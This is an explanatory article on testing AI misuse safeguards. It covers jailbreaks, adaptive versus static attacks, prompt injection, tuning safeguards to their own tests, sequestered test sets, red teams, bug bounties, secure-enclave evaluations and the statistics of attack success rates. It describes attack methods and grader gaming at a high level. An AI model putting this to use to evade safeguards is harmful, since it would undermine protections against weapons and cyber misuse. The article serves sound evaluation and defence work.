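# Independent tests of AI safeguards: sequestered data, fresh red teams, bug bounties and government testing

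## Why tuning a safeguard to its tests weakens the tests as evidence

AI safeguards are measures that stop a deployed AI system from giving harmful help, such as with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Large language models learn things in training that could help with such tasks, and the companies that sell access to them use several layers of protection. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models that run alongside the main one, scan the user's messages and the model's replies and block exchanges that look dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts, and warn or ban users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

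Developers test these safeguards by attacking them, fixing whatever fails and attacking again. The fixes are useful, but once a developer has used a test to improve a safeguard, a good score on that test is weaker evidence that the safeguard will withstand a new attacker.

### Counting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work for one question but not the next. A universal jailbreak works for most or all of a set of harmful requests in a domain. This is more serious because a person planning real harm needs answers to many questions.

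The definition of a "universal" jailbreak varies between studies. In the bug bounty described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which offered outsiders payment for reporting failures, a single jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successors of that system with eight questions. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

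Testers usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful help. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. A grader, more often a language model than a person, decides whether each response counts as a success.

The rate also depends on what one counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are the share of harmful requests that the system answered at least once in many tries. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392, the number of tries in one study they re-examined. They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older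 model, Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak. Asking each one fifty times at a high randomness setting produced a "success" on 83% of them.

### The tuning loop

A developer runs a set of attacks, collects the ones that got through, either retrains the safeguard on them or lowers the score at which a classifier blocks, and then tests again. OpenAI says of jailbreaks reported in GPT-5.6 that "we reproduce, mitigate and retest". Lowering the blocking score also makes the classifier turn away more harmless users, so developers cannot keep lowering it until no attack gets through.

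Cunningham and colleagues recorded several rounds of attack and redesign. Attackers had found two ways around the previous classifiers, so the team replaced those classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question. A red team (people who try to defeat a safeguard to assess it) then found serious jailbreaks, those answering more than five of the eight questions, at about half the earlier rate per query. The team redesigned the system twice more, mainly to cut costs, and each redesign faced a new round of attacks. The last version had the lowest rate, although the four rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 jailbreaks.

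Suppose there are 100 ways to disguise a harmful request, and a new safeguard misses 30 of them. The developer tests it on ten of these disguises and three get through, which correctly puts the attack success rate at 30%. The developer then retrains the safeguard on those three and repeats the test, and the measured rate falls to zero.

Of the 90 disguises outside the test set, 27 worked before the repair. If retraining taught the safeguard to recognise only the three it had seen, all 27 still work, and an attacker who comes up with a new disguise succeeds 30% of the time, as before. If each repair also blocked one near relative, 24 still work and the rate is 27%. The retraining may instead have taught the safeguard something general, reducing the rate to almost nothing. The test score would be zero in all three cases, so nobody could use it to tell which had happened.

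The evidence so far suggests that real repairs may not generalise well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of them, but the new attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. These attacks were adaptive, so the attacker revised them in response to how the target behaved, whereas a static attack is fixed in advance.

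That comparison probably overstates the damage from tuning alone, because the new attacks were stronger as well as unfamiliar. Other studies found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against a related problem, instructions that an attacker plants in material the system reads. On one small open model, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a family of static attacks succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, while the strongest adaptive method succeeded 5% to 9% of the time on every model it was tried on. None of these studies separates the effect of tuning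 from the effect of a better attacker, but they do show that a safeguard can stop nearly all known attacks and still have a substantial failure rate against others.

### Four routes from the test to the developer

The most obvious problem is that a test's attack prompts can end up in the training data, where the safeguard can learn them one by one. Even careful developers can end up fitting a safeguard to its test set. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated some of their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges, using only red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. They then combined pairs of detectors and chose the weight given to each by minimising attack success on that same test set. The harm was probably slight, because they were fitting a single number and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. It would be greater with dozens of adjustable settings.

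Even when every test prompt is new, the attack methods may be ones the safeguard was trained to stop. Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' training prompts in the style of known jailbreaks, and its 10,000 test prompts included many of the most effective attacks then in circulation. This was sensible engineering, but it means the 4.4% figure is most informative about attacks similar to known ones. Repairs can be even narrower, as *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns, because a defender who works from one headline rate may patch the set-up behind it and miss other variants of the same attack.

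The grader's habits are a subtler matter. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a test will show, on average, as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a true rate of 20% and a grader that raises no false alarms and catches 90% of real successes. The measured rate is 18%. Now let the developer tune against this grader for months, until the harmful answers that remain are mostly of a kind the grader overlooks, and it catches only 45%. The measured rate drops to 9% and nobody is any safer. Graders do have such blind spots. In a public trial of its classifiers, Anthropic found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Re-running it would have changed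 only 0.26% of all outcomes, which is minor, but tuning against a grader can enlarge a minor flaw. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders open to gaming and checked their own successful attacks by hand.

The last route is shipping whichever version passed, which weakens the test as evidence even if none of its content leaks. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions, each of which truly fails against 2% of attacks, and tries each on 100 attacks. Any one version has a 13% chance of a perfect score by luck (0.98 to the power of 100). If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score, and the developer ships that version. Real candidates resemble one another and face the same test, so the effect is smaller, but the shipped version's score still tends to overstate its safety.

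A safeguard can be tuned to its tests in several ways at once. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, citing offline tests and a programme of jailbreak "testing and remediation". The claim may well be true, but part of the evidence for it comes from the same programme that guided the repairs.

### Four practices that try to close the routes

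A sequestered test set is evaluation data that the people tuning a safeguard cannot see and can use for scoring only under restrictions. It is meant to keep them from tuning the safeguard to specific test items. Limiting the number of scores also makes it harder to select a version that did well by luck, though reusing the set gradually weakens the protection. The set does little to prevent tuning to familiar attack ideas if its attacks draw on the same published jailbreaks that everyone else uses.

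A red team is fresh if the developer did not use its members, methods or earlier findings to build the safeguard. Its main purpose is to supply attack ideas that the safeguard has not been exposed to. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer trains on the red team's queries only when patching the jailbreaks they reveal, so that the safeguards do not "overfit" to the team's strategies. This exception is large, because each patch adapts the safeguard to that team's attacks and so makes the team a little less fresh.

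Public jailbreak challenges and bug bounties also seek attack ideas, by recruiting many strangers. If they test the version of a safeguard already in use, they can reveal that it passed its earlier tests by luck. The developer generally still provides the questions and the grader. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout its public trial. Such a freeze, during which nobody may alter the safeguard until the assessment is finished, ties the result to one identifiable version.

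Testing by government institutes could in principle close all four routes, since an institute can write its own items, develop its own attacks, do its own grading and stay out of the decision to ship. The UK institute initially planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association. Practice has been more mixed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak of that model's cyber safeguards, and that it worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. The developer therefore knew the questions in advance. The finding still stands, because leaked questions make a safeguard more likely to pass, and this one failed. If the experts had found no jailbreak, the result would have been much weaker evidence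 because the queries came from OpenAI.

### What it means to certify a safeguard

From here on, a test result "certifies" a safeguard only to the extent that it supports a claim about a stated version of the system, a stated kind of attacker, a stated amount of effort and a stated threshold of harm. A claim that omits any of these is too vague to check. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise asks developers to begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent, and recommends naming the attackers and assumptions involved.

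A safeguard can pass a test against one group of attackers and fail against another. Participants in the bounty for one of the intermediate systems that Cunningham and colleagues built found no jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Both results are sound, but they are evidence about different attackers.

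The effort needed to defeat a safeguard matters as much as whether it can be defeated. UK AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but for two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one and more than 7 hours to defeat the other. Test results also go out of date when safeguards change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers consider a new round of red-teaming before release whenever they add safeguards in response to a risk.

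Clymer and colleagues show how the effort an attack requires affects the harm to expect. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who is prepared to spend more than two weeks on the attempt. If the plan takes r requests to the model and the novice can use Q answers a day, the requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion, estimated from how long red-teamers needed. Some attackers will give up before then. The developer uses estimates of how many people make the attempt, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do to calculate the expected harm that the AI system adds, then compares it with a threshold set beforehand. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the purpose of a red-team result is to estimate how long evasion would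 take.

It also needs two kinds of test. Attacks on the system with every safeguard running supply E(r). Tests of the same model with its safeguards removed are needed to measure how far a novice would get with the model's full help, and so how much a successful jailbreak would release. The first kind of test cannot replace the second, because a system that gives no harmful help may contain a model that cannot give any, or a very dangerous model behind a filter that the testers happened not to beat.

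Developers set up capability tests and safety tests differently. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use. OpenAI ran its published evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards but presumably with the model's own refusal training in place, so the scores represent neither the product people use nor the model with all its protections removed.

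## How a sequestered test set is built and what its score shows

The builders of a sequestered test set first collect harmful requests and the attacks that disguise them. They record who wrote each prompt, when, and by what method, because later steps depend on those details. MLCommons (2026), an industry-backed nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, plans to keep such a record for every prompt in its safety benchmark, AILuminate.

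The collector then gives one part of the material to the developer for training and practice. The rest goes to a custodian, an organisation that stores this hidden data, controls every use of it and does not help tune the safeguard. A separate team inside the developer's company can be the custodian, but outsiders then have only the company's word that nobody looked at the hidden data.

The custodian chooses the grader and the passing threshold before anyone computes a score. If the parties set the threshold afterwards, they can pick one that the safeguard already meets. The grader's design may also need to stay secret. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that MLCommons keeps the exact make-up of its grader secret because a developer could otherwise install the grader as a filter and get a perfect score from a system that was not perfectly safe.

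Next, the developer freezes the system and the custodian runs the test. AILuminate's rules forbid a company from advertising a score for a system whose weights, standing instructions or safety features differ from those tested.

Finally, the custodian returns only an aggregate score. A success rate on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so it gives the developer at most about 10 bits of information. A list of which prompts succeeded could give up to 1,000 bits and would show the developer what to repair. Without that list, the developer loses some useful feedback and has to use the practice part to find faults. Many custodians compromise, as AILuminate does by returning an overall grade and a grade for each of its 12 hazard categories. Even a single score reveals a little about the set each time, so the set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use.

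### Why the split must follow the attacker

Randomly splitting 1,000 attack prompts in half makes the test far too easy. People who find a trick that works tend to reuse it, changing the request or a few words each time, so a random split leaves near-copies of the same prompt in both halves.

Suppose 20 attackers write 50 prompts each, and each attacker uses a different trick. If the prompts are split at random, with half going to the developer and half kept hidden by the custodian, the developer gets about 25 examples of every trick. Suppose the trained safeguard misses 5% of prompts that use a trick it has seen and 40% of those that use a new one. The attack success rate on the hidden half is then 5%. If the prompts are instead split by attacker, with ten attackers' prompts going to the developer and the other ten's to the custodian, the rate is 40%, which is also the rate to expect from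 a new attacker with a new trick.

Medical imaging researchers have the same problem, because two scans of one person are likely to look alike. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a collaboration of American radiology and medical-physics societies, releases about 80% of its scans and keeps about 20% back for testing algorithms. It keeps all of a patient's scans in the same group. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how, when a new batch arrives, the center first checks each patient's ID against earlier batches and puts a returning patient's scans with the older ones.

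Assigning whole patients at random can leave the two sides unbalanced. MIDRC therefore sorts new patients by clinical site, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and draws at random within each group. In 2,000 simulated splits of 5,000 patients, this usually matched the two sides more closely than plain random assignment, though it gave little or no benefit for very rare groups. Someone splitting attacks could sort attackers by language, skill and area of harm, but the groups would become too small to split much sooner, since a red-teaming programme has far fewer attackers than MIDRC has patients.

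Splitting by attacker also fails to the extent that attackers copy one another. Two people who read the same forum can bring the same trick to both sides of the split. A stricter split puts all attacks that work by the same mechanism, called a family, on the same side, which requires a rule for assigning each attack to a family. In a separate release, MLCommons (2026) introduced a classification that gives each single-message attack exactly one category, according to how it manipulates the model. The rule makes the split repeatable, but an attack that combines mechanisms from opposite sides will still put one of them on both sides.

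Holding out whole families of attack methods gives a harsher test than many users need. Many real attackers start with known tricks, and blocking those is useful even if the safeguard fails on new ones. A custodian with enough material could report two rates, one for new people using familiar methods and one for unfamiliar methods. The gap between them would directly measure how well the safeguard's training generalises.

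The harmful requests need splitting too. If both sides of the split cover the same few topics, a safeguard can do well by recognising those topics, and the score will overstate how well it handles requests that nobody thought to include.

### The held-out exchanges in *Constitutional Classifiers++*

Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They split their data by attacker, so none of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data.

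The researchers ran each classifier over the recorded exchanges. They counted an attack as successful if the grader judged the complete answer harmful and the classifier had not flagged it at any point. A classifier therefore got full credit even if it flagged an answer only near the end, which the researchers note may understate the attack success rate. They also set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Without a common refusal rate, a classifier could look more robust just by refusing more harmless conversations.

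Much of the testing concerned a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and takes the main model's internal activity as input instead of its text. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. A probe that uses every layer has many adjustable weights, about 190,000 for an open model such as Gemma 3 27B. Anthropic fitted these weights without using the held-out red-teamers' exchanges, so the 1.4% is evidence that the probe recognises attacks by people whose exchanges it was not trained on.

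The design decisions made after training were less independent. The researchers tuned the weights of their combined classifiers on the test set itself, so the combined score is a training score with respect to those weights. Anyone could have picked equal weights without seeing any data, so a sceptical reader can use the equal-weights score instead, which was almost as good for the combinations that included a probe. The production system's weights were also close to equal, at 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the other classifier.

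The equal-weights comparison does not cover the other design choices, though. The paper used the same exchanges to compare training methods, the number of layers the probe reads, and how many consecutive tokens (word fragments) it averages over. The paper's standard setting of 16 tokens was about the best in that comparison. If these results guided the design, 1.4% is the best result from many variants and probably makes the probe look slightly better than it is. The usual remedy is a third group of red-teamers whose exchanges nobody scores until the design is final.

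The test also lacked independence from the developer, which held the data itself with no outside custodian. Its independence from the training data is doubtful too. The red-teaming programme gave participants a set list of target questions, so the held-out exchanges probably ask for much the same information as the ones used in training. The finished system later faced live attackers in a bounty programme, which provides separate evidence.

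### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

AILuminate does have an outside custodian. It tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and unqualified financial or medical advice. For each language, MLCommons lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. For the first release, Ghosh and colleagues made only a tenth of the practice set free to download and offered the rest on request. The wider family of benchmarks, which now includes tests with jailbreaks and images, has 59,624 test prompts, and its developers have benchmarked 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

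A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. Most grades depend on how this score compares with that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A system with at most half the reference's score gets "Very Good", and one with more than three times the reference's score gets "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, at 0.1%. If the small open models improve, an unchanged system can therefore drop a grade.

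The main weakness here is how MLCommons split the prompts into practice and hidden sets. Ghosh and colleagues report that both sets are random draws from one pool, which three suppliers wrote in roughly equal shares, so each supplier's habits appear in both. Suppliers could also write some prompts as variants of a single seed, and a random draw will often put one variant in the practice set and another in the hidden set. A system that had memorised the practice prompts word for word would still do noticeably worse on the hidden ones, but one that had learned the suppliers' general style could do well on both, and the official score would not show it. MLCommons required suppliers to hand over the templates for seeded prompts, so it should be able to keep each seed's variants in the same set in future.

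Developers also get some access to the grader. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the private grader to score answers to about half of the full prompt set, chosen at random. Developers may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. They never see how the grader works, but with enough practice runs they could learn what kinds of answer it accepts.

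### Custodians who run the test themselves

A custodian can run the tests as well as look after the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its long-standing evaluation of face-recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A developer sends NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST supplies no training images, and the program must not adapt to the images it receives or try to contact a server. If NIST catches a program trying to contact a server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its test reports.

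NIST starts with a validation step, which checks only that the program gives the same outputs at NIST as it gave the developer. The images for this step need not resemble the test images, so developers learn nothing about the test from them. Developers may submit a new version only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly they can tune their programs to the test. The tests can be very large, and for a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images.

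This arrangement has two advantages over having the custodian send out questions and collect answers. The test items stay with the custodian, and the custodian knows exactly which program produced the score.

Language model developers usually keep the model on their own servers, so the custodian has to send the prompts to the company whose product is under test. MLCommons also needs the provider's permission, because thousands of harmful prompts from an ordinary account would set off the provider's abuse detection. It therefore uses agreed testing channels. These are hard to avoid, but they let the provider tell which traffic is the test, and the resulting score presumably doesn't reflect account monitoring, which is one of the safeguards.

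Until recently, evaluators relied on contracts and promises not to log their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google tried in August 2026. Both sides put their confidential material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. They first agree on the code that will run there, and the hardware then provides evidence that it is running that code. This keeps the model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the prompts hidden from Google.

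Two organisations used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the nonprofit institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of work in the field, reports that the evaluators could not inspect all of the code and that Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about what was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. AVERI graded its own run and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is evidence that the method can work for a model that fits on one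 graphics processor, but it doesn't show the public how safe that model is. To test a full set of safeguards, the parties would also need to put the developer's classifiers in the enclave.

### How precise the score is

Suppose a custodian tries 1,000 hidden prompts and 100 succeed. If the prompts were independent of one another, the usual 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate would be

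p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. With p = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%.

The formula works badly for rates near zero, where an exact binomial interval is better. For example, the threshold for AILuminate's "Excellent" grade is 0.1%. A system that gives 12 violating answers to 12,000 prompts is exactly on that threshold, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. For a single hazard category with 1,000 prompts, the threshold is one violating answer, and the interval is from almost zero to 0.56%.

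These intervals all assume that the prompts are independent, which is wrong if a few people wrote most of them. Suppose the 1,000 prompts came from 20 attackers who wrote 50 each. Four of them succeeded 20 times each, another four succeeded 5 times each, and the other twelve never succeeded. The total is still 100 successes, but the interval now depends on how much the attackers' success rates vary. Those rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 15.9 percentage points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, and multiplying by 2.09, the appropriate figure for a sample of 20, gives an interval of 2.6% to 17.4%, which is four times as wide as the first one.

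More generally, when each attacker writes m prompts, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the results are for two prompts by the same attacker. It is 0 if they are no more alike than prompts by different people, and 1 if each attacker's prompts all succeed or all fail. In the example ρ is about 0.27 and the variance is 14 times as large, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 71 independent ones. If the same 20 people wrote another 1,000 prompts, the total would be worth only about 73. Getting the original 1,000 prompts from 100 people instead would make them worth nearly 300, and the interval would shrink to roughly 6.5% to 13.5%. Anyone with money to spend on a test set should recruit more attackers before asking for more prompts.

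The same arithmetic applies to the probe that let through 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges. If the exchanges were independent, the interval would be 1.1% to 1.7%. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many red-teamers produced them. If 50 red-teamers contributed equally and ρ were only 0.1, the interval would be about 0.3% to 2.5%. The uncertainty in AILuminate's scores is harder to quantify because three suppliers provide very little data on how much the scores would change with prompts from a fourth.

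None of these intervals accounts for grader error, which may matter more. Ghosh and colleagues considered it the largest source of uncertainty they had observed in AILuminate's scores. They built the grader to avoid missing harmful answers, so it wrongly marks many acceptable answers as violations. This also inflates the reference system's violation rate, so it distorts the relative grades less than the raw percentages. Adding prompts does not remove errors that the grader makes consistently. MLCommons also cites a 2026 analysis by Messing in which disagreement between graders over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements.

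### What a good score supports

If the custodian in the 20-attacker example did everything right, the result would support an estimate that attacks succeed between about 3% and 17% of the time. The estimate would apply to people recruited in the same way who make similar requests and write their attacks without seeing how this version responds. The test can expose a safeguard that has merely memorised its practice attacks. It also allows a fair comparison between two versions, particularly if both face the same prompts. A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one, because a safeguard that fails against fixed prompts is unlikely to do better against people who can revise theirs.

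A good score does not show that the safeguard would resist someone who adapts their attacks to it. AILuminate's suppliers wrote its prompts to represent two kinds of user: one who asks for harmful material directly and one who knows a few basic tricks. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapts to a particular model to get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval revised its attack prompts automatically, which raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

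The score also doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to evade the safeguard. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on an estimate of that time, which testers can get only by watching people try.

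## How sequestered test sets lose their value

A hidden test set is most useful the first time anyone runs it. After that it gradually becomes less independent, sometimes because of how the custodian runs the test and sometimes because attackers and models change while the set stays the same.

### Repeated scoring

Each score the custodian returns gives the developer a little information about the hidden prompts. Suppose a developer changes one setting in a safeguard, resubmits it, and keeps the change only if the attack success rate falls. Some of the changes kept this way improve the safeguard in general, while others just happen to suit the prompts in this set, and the developer can't tell which are which. Over hundreds of rounds, the changes that only suit this set accumulate, even though the developer never sees a prompt. Limiting submissions reduces the number of rounds. Coarse scores,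 such as AILuminate's five grades, hide the effect of small changes because most adjustments would leave the grade unchanged. Retiring prompts after some number of uses makes what the developer has learned about them useless.

These limits can leave rankings almost unchanged. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a new entry clearly beats the team's previous best. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Some organisers have released scores far more freely. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which includes a review of how competitions are run, reports that the organisers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest for AI systems, had returned about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged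 the risk of overfitting.

The older evidence on how much harm this does is fairly reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. Although they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The newest classifiers therefore lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, when they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting classifiers to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned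 almost to its original level.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked at 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform that scores entrants on one part of a test set during the contest and on another part at the end. They found little overfitting, typically under one percentage point even among the top entries. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a particle-physics contest in which a team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and fell from first place to eighth when the organisers revealed the final ranking.

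This reassurance may not extend far to safeguards. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is right 55% of the time, but if the measured attack success rate is 1%, the same error could mean a true rate of 2%. The competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers also somewhat resemble safeguard tests. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which poses the same problem as thousands of attack prompts from a handful of attackers.

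Scores on small test sets can be unstable. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest for AI agents that manage industrial equipment. Some entries with high public scores lost 18 to 26 points in the hidden phase, while another rose from 45 to 64. Most of the scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a single scenario was worth about nine points, so chance probably explains a good part of these swings.

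The larger difference is that nobody was trying to make ImageNet's photographs hard to recognise, whereas attackers change their inputs on purpose. Small, unintended differences in how people selected the images were enough to raise the best classifier's error rate from 17% to 28%. A safeguard's score on a hidden set could therefore be badly wrong for the next attacker, even if its developer did not overfit to that set. A stable ranking is also less useful here, because although it can help someone choose between two safeguards, someone deciding whether to release a system needs the failure rate itself.

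### Leaks into training data

Test prompts can also get into the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 1,205 newly commissioned arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, designed to match a popular public set called GSM8k. The two sets seem to be similarly difficult, since people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Yet some language models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

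The scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that these models had become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. This is a weak reason to expect the same of safeguards, because there is no equivalent of the few rules of school arithmetic that would cover every way of disguising a harmful request.

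Contamination can also be hard to spot from scores alone. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained one version of its French and English language models on benchmark test questions. That version's average score rose only to about the level of the best comparable models, so it would not have looked suspicious. It also did at least as well as the uncontaminated versions on tests that had not leaked much. To catch a model like this, a tester would need something like GSM1k, a new test set that closely matches an old one.

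The closest thing to such a comparison for safeguards is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

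Differences between the two sets inflate such gaps. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with 10 of the new ones. A classifier that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one without any overfitting. This does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, because its other published figures imply that it flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

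A better explanation may be that the new prompts differed in kind from the public ones. Many of the public prompts asked openly for something harmful or used well-known jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, while Young wrote many of the new ones to sound like business or research enquiries. In one published example, a supposed supplier asks how to access a company's vendor database, a request that a sensible safeguard might well let through. Young accepts that such differences, rather than leaked data, could explain the gap.

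The ranking changed too, unlike ImageNet's. Among the nine classifiers with published scores on both sets, Qwen3Guard fell from first to fifth and Meta's small LlamaGuard-3-1B rose from sixth to first. But LlamaGuard-3-1B also blocked 36% of the harmless prompts in the full test. Overblocking barely lowers a classifier's score on a set where 135 of 145 prompts are harmful, so LlamaGuard-3-1B's rise is poor evidence that it generalises well.

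*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop. On a test that overlapped with public data, a widely used attack detector got a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On 200 prompts from another collection, JailbreakBench, it caught no attacks and scored zero. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the type of prompt may be part of the reason. The detector's makers designed it to find instructions planted in text, and these JailbreakBench prompts are mostly plain requests.

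AILuminate is better suited to a clean comparison because its practice and official prompts come from the same pool. Ghosh and colleagues describe reserve prompts that MLCommons can rotate into the official set to look for overfitting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets a higher standard of evidence, under which researchers would decide on the design in advance, record how developers used the benchmark to choose between versions, and separately measure the safeguard on the outcome that the benchmark is supposed to represent. That separate measurement would have to include tests against attackers who adapt.

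Secret prompts can also leak when a custodian sends them to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams, since the company can log every question. Zhang and colleagues thought providers were unlikely to train on their problems, but kept a few finished ones out of the test as a precaution. If a later model does much better on the problems they sent than on the ones they kept, that suggests a leak. The secure enclave that Google piloted is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

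### Privileged access

A test can also favour developers who get more chances at it. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

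To see how much a company gains by entering many versions of a model and keeping the best score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a company that enters many versions will benefit from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

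Access to the questions mattered too. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, by the paper's estimates. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

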